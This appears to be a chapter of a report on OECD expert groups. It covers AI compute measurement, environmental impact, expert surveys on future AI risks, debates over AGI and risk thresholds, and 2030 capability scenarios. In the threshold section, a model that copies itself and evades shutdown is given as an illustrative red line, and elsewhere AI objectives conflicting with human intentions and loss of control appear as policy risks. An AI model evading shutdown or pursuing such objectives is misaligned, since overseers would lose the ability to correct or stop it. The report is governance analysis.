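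The acknowledgements in the OECD paper give more detail about who did what than those in most of the network's papers. Celine Caira of the OECD led the drafting, and Lennart Heim, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, contributed to it. The experts supplied the definition of AI compute, the planning framework and a survey. Developing the definition took eight meetings and interviews with more than 25 people.

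Companies that sell compute were well represented. Of the 61 people listed as co-chairs, members and observers in February 2023, 16 came from business, including employees of Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Intel and IBM. They knew the industry better than most officials could, but their employers would benefit if governments decided that they needed more compute. The blueprint is fairly restrained about that need. It notes that students and junior researchers can do valuable work on a powerful laptop, and it distinguishes between "scaling up" (building a few large systems for advanced research) and "scaling out" (giving many people access to smaller ones). Thailand and Indonesia had scaled out by installing small clusters in universities.

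The blueprint sorts its advice under three headings, each with a list of questions for officials:

| Heading | Subjects | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Supply and demand, now and in future | How much of the country's general-purpose compute could run AI? |
| Effectiveness | Skills, law, research and access | Do usage rights keep universities or small firms out? |
| Resilience | Security, ownership, supply chains and sustainability | Can the electricity grid support future needs sustainably? |

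The blueprint has dozens of these questions and no scoring system, so it is closer to a checklist than a plan. Some of the questions are hard to answer even in principle. For example, a country might have a university supercomputer, a data centre owned by an American company, and researchers who rent servers in Ireland. The supercomputer is clearly domestic, but under the blueprint each government decides whether the other two count as domestic. Two countries with identical resources could therefore report very different totals.

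How countries rank also depends on the measure used. The blueprint uses the Top500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, as a rough guide. In November 2022 China had 32% of the machines on the list and the United States had 25%, but the United States had 44% of the total performance and China had 11%. Neither share measures the computing power available for AI, because the list covers supercomputers used mainly for science, and entry is voluntary.

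Better data were scarce for several reasons:

- Most data centres run AI alongside other work, and few operators separate the two. Google put machine learning at less than 15% of its energy use between 2019 and 2021.
- Cloud companies regard figures on capacity and customers as commercially sensitive. One large provider gave the group an estimate of its customers' spending on AI but refused to be named.
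- Most of the available data concerned training. Running a finished model takes little compute each time, but over the model's lifetime it usually takes more than training did.
- Job statistics did not distinguish AI compute specialists from other computing staff, and nobody had fully mapped the supply chains.

The group's survey suggests that many organisations could not have supplied the figures anyway. It drew 118 responses in March and April 2022. Of the 78 people who answered a question on measurement, only 27% said their organisation had tools to measure its AI compute. Another 22% used some metrics irregularly, 31% had none and 20% did not know. The sample was small and uneven, with 24% of respondents in the United States and 2% in Africa, so these percentages are only a rough indication.

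### Counting cloud regions

The OECD next tried to measure compute that outsiders could observe, rather than total capacity. *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* (Lehdonvirta, Wu et al., 2025) presents a method for mapping the AI chips that anyone can rent from a commercial cloud provider. The OECD developed it with researchers from Oxford University Innovation. Caira, who had led the drafting of the blueprint, co-wrote the paper.

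The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* describes a method that covers nine cloud providers, which together receive over 70% of the world's spending on public cloud services. The providers divide their networks into regions, each with one or more data centres. Researchers use the providers' websites and customer interfaces to record which AI chips each region offers, then group the results by country.

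A smaller pilot study in 2023 covered six providers and found 187 regions in 39 economies. Of these regions, 101 were in OECD countries. The 38 OECD members divided as follows:

| Public cloud compute in the country | OECD members |
|---|---|
| Suitable for training and running advanced AI | 13 |
| Suitable for running AI, but not for training large models | 4 |
| None found | 21 |

TIME reported that the researchers call these categories the "Compute North", the "Compute South" and "Compute Deserts".

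A country classed as a compute desert may still have AI compute, because the method leaves out government-funded supercomputers and private clusters, such as those that AI developers build for their own use. A country could host one of the world's largest training centres and still count as a desert if only the owner could use it. Its companies could also rent chips abroad. The OECD argues that location still matters because nearby servers respond faster, data centres bring investment, and a government can regulate equipment on its own territory.

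The method also records whether a type of chip is available but not how many there are. The automated version that the OECD now publishes has the same limitation. It examines smaller units called availability zones, sorts chips into four tiers and gives each zone the tier of its best chip. A zone with a handful of NVIDIA A100s, a fairly old model, therefore gets the same tier as one with thousands of the much newer B300s.

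National percentages also need careful reading, because they show the share of a country's own zones in each tier. A country whose only zone has top-tier chips scores 100%, while a country with fifty such zones and fifty weaker ones scores 50%. The automated version covers only seven providers so far. Huawei, Oracle and CoreWeave (which specialises in renting out AI chips) are due to be added.

This is partial progress on the group's three original questions. Governments can now compare one kind of compute across borders, but the data still do not show how much compute they have or what they need.

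The compute work has also had less visible influence on policy than the risk work. Clifford Lynch, director of the Coalition for Networked Information, a body concerned with digital research, called the blueprint the first thinking he had seen on planning national AI compute. The OECD has repeated the blueprint's three headings in later policy advice, and it intends to use the cloud data in a planned index of countries' AI policies and capabilities. But it is hard to find a national plan that exists because of the blueprint. Governments had already begun the supercomputer projects and chip subsidies it describes when it appeared.

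This difference is partly due to the groups' tasks. The risk group could read the rules it wanted to align, and it could attach the result to business guidelines that governments had already promised to promote. The compute group needed figures that companies did not have to release and that no OECD standard required governments to collect.

### The environmental half

The group's first paper, *Measuring the Environmental Impacts of Artificial Intelligence Compute and Applications* (2022), covered the climate part of its remit. The OECD produced it jointly with GPAI, nearly two years before the merger. Caira drafted it with Johannes Leon Kirnberger, an outside consultant, after a literature review, a public survey and expert interviews. GPAI contributed through Project RAISE, co-chaired by Raja Chatila of Sorbonne University, Nicolas Miailhe of The Future Society and Lee Tiedrich of Duke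 University.

The paper separates direct from indirect effects. Direct effects come from making, transporting, running and disposing of the equipment. They are mostly harmful and include electricity and water use, carbon emissions and electronic waste. Indirect effects come from what people do with AI and can be harmful or beneficial. An AI system that balances supply and demand on an electricity grid may cut emissions, while one that persuades people to buy more goods may raise them.

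Suppose a power company trains a model to manage its grid. The electricity used in training is a direct environmental impact that the company can meter, at least in principle. The emissions that the model avoids are an indirect benefit, and estimating them means guessing how the grid would have performed without it. If the company subtracts one from the other, the result depends partly on that guess, and the company has an interest in overestimating the benefit.

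The paper found five gaps in the evidence:

- There were no agreed standards for measuring the impacts.
- Countries and companies collected too little data.
- AI's share of computing was hard to isolate.
- Most studies covered only the energy and emissions from running equipment, and neglected its manufacture, transport and disposal.
- Most of the analysis came from experts in rich countries, although the paper expected poorer ones to suffer disproportionately.

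These were sensible priorities, but the OECD has since published much less on them than on compute capacity. The OECD's page about the group, *AI Compute and the Environment*, describes a data-gathering exercise with leading companies on the energy AI compute uses. Another version of the page, *AI Compute*, which seems to be later, refers to the "Expert Group on AI Compute", without "Climate", and does not mention the exercise. The notes to the OECD's cloud data list energy consumption as a subject for future work.

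*Measuring what matters* (2025), a report by the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, found that researchers measured the stages of AI's life cycle inconsistently and relied widely on indirect estimates of energy use. The ITU's follow-up report (2026) still described "crucial gaps" in how people measure and manage energy, water, emissions and electronic waste.

The two halves probably differ in output because data on chips is easier to get than data on environmental impact. To attract customers, cloud companies advertise which chips they offer and where, so researchers can collect that information without asking permission. The companies have no similar reason to publish each data centre's electricity or water use, let alone the share due to AI.

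The climate work had a small influence on the due diligence guidance. In its discussion of risks, the guidance cites a 2022 OECD paper, almost certainly this one, on the impact of AI's computing power. It also lists communities harmed by AI compute among those companies should consult. But separate OECD guidance covers the mining of raw materials and the manufacture of hardware components, so a company that wants to address the full footprint of its AI needs more than one document.

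## Anticipating future AI: surveys, scenarios and risk thresholds

The expert group on AI futures had to help governments prepare for systems that nobody had built, whereas the groups on incidents, risk and compute mostly studied existing technology. The futures group therefore depended on the judgement of people who disagreed about what was coming.

The OECD announced the group in July 2023. The announcement followed a closed workshop on emerging AI risks, which the OECD held as part of an initiative on global existential risks (OECD, 2023). The group's three co-chairs are Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley; Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics; and Michael Schönstein, a German official who moved from the labour ministry to the Federal Chancellery soon after the group began. The OECD's AI staff run the group with the Secretary-General's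 Strategic Foresight Unit, which explores several possible futures rather than predicting one.

According to the OECD, the group began with 54 experts from at least 21 countries, about a third of them women. Unlike the incidents group, it included people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Participants in the first meeting ranged from Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies existential risk, to Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which focuses on the power of technology companies. By June 2024 the group had more than 65 members, and several complained that meetings had become too large for everyone to contribute properly. The group also met only seven times in its first 20 months, rather than the usual once every six to eight weeks.

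### From 131 survey items to thirty priorities

The group's first task was to decide which possible effects of AI deserved governments' attention. The OECD drew up a list from its own research, earlier roundtables and members' suggestions. The list had 131 items: 43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 policy solutions.

From August 2023, members scored every item from 0 to 10 on two scales, which the OECD defined for them. "Importance" combined the size of an effect with its probability. "Actionability" meant how much a group of like-minded countries could achieve, assuming they had the political will. The two scores put each item in one of four categories:

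| | Low actionability | High actionability |
|---|---|---|
| High importance | Heightened attention needed | Policy opportunity |
| Low importance | Not high priority | Nice to have |

For example, a risk that scored 9 for importance and 3 for actionability would need "heightened attention". The OECD also calculated the variance of the scores, which measures how much members disagreed about an item.

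One weakness of the importance scale is that it merges size and probability, so an unlikely catastrophe and a near-certain nuisance could both score 6. Some members thought respondents favoured ideas they already knew, which might help explain why risks scored somewhat higher than benefits. Others pointed out that the survey gave little information about the speed of change, although governments can adapt more easily to a slow transformation than to a fast one. The sample was also small, since only a few dozen experts were invited.

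By June 2024 the list had shrunk slightly, to 21 benefits, 38 risks and 66 policy options. The OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (2024), published on 14 November, selected ten of each. The rows in this table do not match up across columns:

| Benefits | Risks | Policy actions |
|---|---|---|
| Faster scientific breakthroughs | Sophisticated cyberattacks | Clear rules, especially on liability |
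| Economic growth and productivity | Manipulation and disinformation | Limits or bans on harmful uses |
| Less poverty and inequality | Races that put speed before safety | Disclosure by developers |
| Progress on global problems such as climate change | AI objectives that conflict with human intentions | Risk management throughout a system's life |
| Better decisions and forecasts | Excessive concentration of power | Less dangerous competition |
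| Better production and distribution of information | Incidents and disasters in critical systems | Investment in safety research |
| Better healthcare and education | Invasive surveillance | Preparing workers for disruption |
| Better jobs | Governments failing to keep up | Empowering civil society |
| Empowered citizens and civil society | Opaque systems and weak accountability | Preventing excessive concentration of power |
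| Transparent, accountable institutions | Worse inequality | Policies aimed at specific benefits |

Inequality appears as both a benefit and a risk because the outcome depends on who receives the gains. The size of those gains is also uncertain, and *AI's potential futures*, an OECD article about the report, cites widely varying forecasts. At the low end, AI adds between 1% and 7% to world GDP by 2033. At the high end, which the OECD calls speculative, GDP grows tenfold over several decades. The higher figure assumes that somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly meaning AI that matches or exceeds human ability across a wide range of tasks.

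The report also compared these priorities with existing policies to find gaps. One was in foresight, where the OECD wanted governments to invest more. Another was in employment policy, where governments had plans for retraining, which is much less useful if there are few new jobs to train for. The OECD thought they should also consider long-term scenarios in which advanced AI displaces enough labour to change wages and employment fundamentally.

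Most governments could endorse all ten policies when stated this generally. They are more likely to disagree about details, such as who should be liable for harm and which uses to ban.

### Scenarios and unpublished forecasts

OECD staff also used the survey to build scenarios of desirable and undesirable futures. They took the most important 20% of items and kept those in the top half of the actionability scale. In the desirable futures, governments controlled the training and release of high-risk models, the benefits were widely shared, and the public had strong oversight. In the undesirable ones, countries raced to the bottom on safety, criminals often misused AI, and a few people took most of the gains.

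On 9 November 2023, members used these scenarios to look for policies that would lead towards the better futures. The scenarios later informed an OECD Global Strategy Group meeting on the future of global AI governance. However, by leaving out items with low actionability scores, the OECD excluded dangers that experts considered important but hard for governments to prevent, and those may be the ones governments most need to prepare for.

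A second project was supposed to estimate how likely different futures were. In June 2024, the OECD said that the forecasting company Hypermind would help it collect the experts' probability estimates and compare them with those of "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events in many fields. Invitations were due to go out that July.

The group was also drafting a paper on analogies between AI and other technologies that governments regulate, such as nuclear energy and biological weapons. Members had already argued about the nuclear comparison. One thought it misleading because AI's harms are invisible, and others replied that radiation is invisible too.

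The OECD does not appear to have published the forecasts or the paper on analogies, and its summaries of the next two meetings mention neither. The forecasts would have been more useful than the paper, because they would have shown how much the experts disagreed about AGI.

### The dispute over artificial general intelligence

The group's 2023 concept note described AGI as a possible "long-term" development. The OECD acknowledged that views differed on its likelihood and timing, but claimed "broad consensus among experts" that governments should plan for it and reduce its risks well in advance.

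At the first meeting, that same month, members disagreed about whether AGI was possible, what it might do and how much attention it deserved compared with the immediate effects of narrower systems. These disagreements do not directly contradict the concept note, because someone can think that governments should plan for AGI and still want this group to study something else. But some members later questioned whether AGI was a coherent concept, which is harder to reconcile with the note because governments would struggle to plan for something they cannot define.

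Several members made this argument in the most detail in June 2024, when they asked for a dedicated workstream. They said governments needed to start preparing because some experts and industry leaders were predicting AGI by 2027 or sooner. The workstream would cover how to align such systems with human preferences and what to do if people struggled to keep control of them. Supporters also argued that policymakers would need to understand the debate, even if they doubted the predictions, because some AI companies had made AGI their stated mission.

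Opponents thought AGI already received too much attention, from both pessimists and utopians. Early reactions to generative AI might have exaggerated what it could do, and narrower systems could cause enormous problems without becoming AGI. One member said large technology companies often drove the discussion to raise money. Another wanted the group to start with the risks with the best evidence.

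The point about money is a reason to distrust the companies' predictions, but it does not show that the predictions are wrong. The demand for evidence is harder to answer, and it is awkward for a group whose job is to look ahead, because good evidence of a technology's harms is usually available only after people have started using it.

As a middle course, one member suggested studying "mediocre futures" in which a few abilities improve dramatically but familiar faults remain. For instance, language models might become far more capable but still invent facts.

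The dispute continued at a meeting in November 2024. Daniel Faggella, a member who runs the research firm Emerj, wrote that most participants were reluctant to treat the loss of human control as a near-term priority. His account, Emerj's *GPAI and OECD AI Groups Merge*, is one person's impression. It cannot be checked against the OECD's summary, which gives no count of opinions and, under the Chatham House Rule, could not attribute remarks to individuals.

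At the same meeting, members asked how publications should handle such disagreements. One expert proposed publishing the distribution of everyone's opinions instead of seeking consensus. For example, if 20 of 60 experts expected AGI by 2030, a consensus report might say only that "views differ", while a minister reading the distribution would learn that a third of the experts expected it within a few years. Members had wanted something like this from the beginning, when they agreed to avoid a "forced consensus".

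### Thresholds for advanced AI

The group's study of thresholds did publish a distribution of opinion, although on policy rather than AGI. A threshold is a point, set in advance, at which a developer or government must take additional precautions. Governments and companies had promised to set thresholds at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, but there was little agreement on how to do it. The study covered four main types:

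| Type | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute threshold | Computing power used to train a model | The EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations |
| Capability threshold | What a model can do, together with the safeguards this requires | A model that can find serious software flaws needs stronger security |
| Red line | Abilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards | A model that can copy itself and evade shutdown |
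| Risk threshold | Probability and severity of harm | No more than a stated chance of a fatal accident each year |

Only the compute example is a real rule. The other three are illustrations.

The OECD opened its *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* in summer 2024 on behalf of the co-chairs, and it drew 45 participants. A larger expert survey followed in September and October. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) report in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* that 166 of the 379 people they invited took part. The OECD had told the November 2024 meeting that all 166 belonged to ONE AI, but 111 of the invitations went to researchers outside the network, so some respondents may not have been members.

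The survey collected views on 98 statements. All questions were optional, and the number of answers fell from about 160 for the early statements to about 113 for the last ones.

Respondents generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. They wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify and authorities could enforce, with different types for different purposes. For example, a compute threshold might determine which models need closer scrutiny, and a capability threshold which ones a company can release. Respondents widely agreed that compute should not be the sole test of whether a system poses an unacceptable risk.

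Respondents were divided over what else compute thresholds were useful for. Supporters said compute was easy to measure and verify. Critics said developers could game the limit and that it would soon be out of date. Respondents also disagreed about how to justify a particular threshold and how many levels there should be.

Most thought a company that crossed a threshold should say so publicly and tell the main stakeholders, but they reached no consensus on what it should do next. This is a serious gap because, without agreed consequences such as a pause in development, a threshold does little more than require companies to report that they have crossed it.

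Conflicts of interest were a major concern. A company that assesses its own model could stay below a risk threshold by underestimating the danger, deliberately or not. Outside auditors would help, but like the company, they have no reliable methods for estimating many of the risks, and tests of what models can do also have limits.

When members discussed the results in November, they questioned whether thresholds were always the right tool. A speed limit makes sense if danger rises steeply above a certain speed, but not every AI risk has such a point. The survey could not resolve this because it included no direct question about whether thresholds were appropriate. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that this omission may have implied that thresholds were appropriate.

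The OECD and Britain's AI Security Institute discussed risk thresholds with people from the nuclear and aviation industries at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* cites a US Federal Aviation Administration rule that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing must have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Regulators can set such a figure because an aircraft has a specific job and the industry has decades of accident data, whereas advanced AI has many uses and a short history. Somebody at the summit objected that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it, so inexperience may be a reason to start with rough figures rather than none.

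### Choosing what to study in 2025

The November 2024 meeting also considered three projects for the following year. Yuko Harayama, who headed GPAI's Tokyo Centre, presented them:

- **Agentic AI:** analyse the benefits and risks of systems that act with some independence, and classify them.
- **Red lines:** find limits on AI in high-risk industries that would be both technically achievable and politically feasible.
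- **Safe AI by design:** collect tools and good practices for building safer systems.

Members welcomed the proposals but broadly agreed that the group should concentrate on scenarios, which it did best. They wanted to explore how AI's abilities might develop, and then how they might affect areas such as healthcare, education and the media. One expert thought the work on red lines was well timed, because the EU's bans were about to take effect, but warned that bans could block useful applications.

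At the group's seventh meeting, on 17 March 2025, agentic AI was the only one of the three projects that remained. The other main subject was capability scenarios.

According to the OECD (2025), Ashley Zlatinov of Anthropic showed the meeting how Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a recent model, could help congressional staff by analysing legislation, suggesting policies and drafting emails. Participants worried that errors would accumulate over a long task. If a system gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete a 20-step task without a mistake only about 36% of the time.

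Experts disagreed about how to define agentic AI. Rossi described systems that can act on the world, consult resources, use tools, and choose which processes or resources to use. Some experts replied that AI systems had always pursued objectives, and that only the ability to take actions such as sending emails and modifying files was new. Another doubted that "agentic AI" was a coherent category. They also left unresolved whether the user or the developer should be liable if a system ignores its instructions.

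Schönstein proposed four levels of progress by 2035 for the capability scenarios, from a plateau to a transformative advance. Several experts objected that the levels formed a nearly straight line from less capable to more capable AI, when the future would also depend on how reliable the systems were, who controlled them and how widely people used them. Others thought adding so many variables would make the scenarios impossible to compare. The suggested compromise was to deal with technical abilities first and social conditions later.

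Experts also thought 2035 was too distant, because AI might advance extremely quickly and policymakers needed to know what could happen by 2030. The group agreed to consider several dates.

### Four scenarios for 2030

The resulting paper, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 3 February 2026. It presents four scenarios based on research, expert interviews and the extrapolation of past trends. OECD staff drafted the text, members of the futures group commented on it, and delegations from nine countries contributed. The acknowledgements list Russell among the outside experts.

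| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | What it needs from people |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Tasks that take a person hours, with unreliable results | Detailed prompts, context and checking |
| Progress slows | Well-defined tasks that take a person hours or days | Clear instructions and review of important decisions |
| Progress continues | Many professional digital tasks that might take a person a month | General direction and limits |
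| Progress accelerates | Cognitive work at or above human level | Collaboration where necessary |

The paper rates all four as plausible but assigns them no probabilities. This was reasonable, since the experts consulted had little confidence in their own predictions, but it limits the paper's usefulness. A government would prepare very differently for a 2% chance of human-level AI than for a 40% chance, and the paper gives no basis for choosing between those figures. The Hypermind forecasts were meant to supply this information.

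The paper nevertheless includes AGI and superintelligence as variants of its fastest scenario, and so treats as plausible within five years what the group's 2023 concept note had called a long-term possibility. The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* notes that the scenarios also contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment led by Yoshua Bengio, who was a member of the futures group.

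The paper's evidence ends in October 2025. By then, AI was outperforming human experts on a test of PhD-level science questions, on which it had scored slightly above chance in 2023. In another test, of digital tasks from 44 occupations, expert graders rated the leading system's work as equal to or better than a human's 47.6% of the time. The length of software tasks that AI could complete with a 50% success rate had been doubling every seven months.

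Progress has not stalled since. In late 2026, leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In software, at least, AI has already reached roughly the level that the "progress slows" scenario describes for 2030. If the length of these tasks keeps doubling every seven months from a starting point of one day, AI would manage a month's work (about 20 working days) by around mid-2029, or sooner if the trend is faster. That would fit the "progress continues" scenario.

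The experts who objected to 2035 were therefore right to want nearer dates. The member who proposed studying "mediocre futures" also had a point. In the 2026 paper, Hobbs and colleagues wrote that AI still invented facts and was poor at continual learning, physical tasks and reasoning in less widely used languages.

*AI Scenarios 2030*, from the UK government's science office (GO-Science), also updates earlier scenarios, partly because AI had advanced "dramatically" since 2023. The OECD's scenarios may soon need updating too, because the slowest assumes that AI in 2030 will be about as capable as in October 2025.
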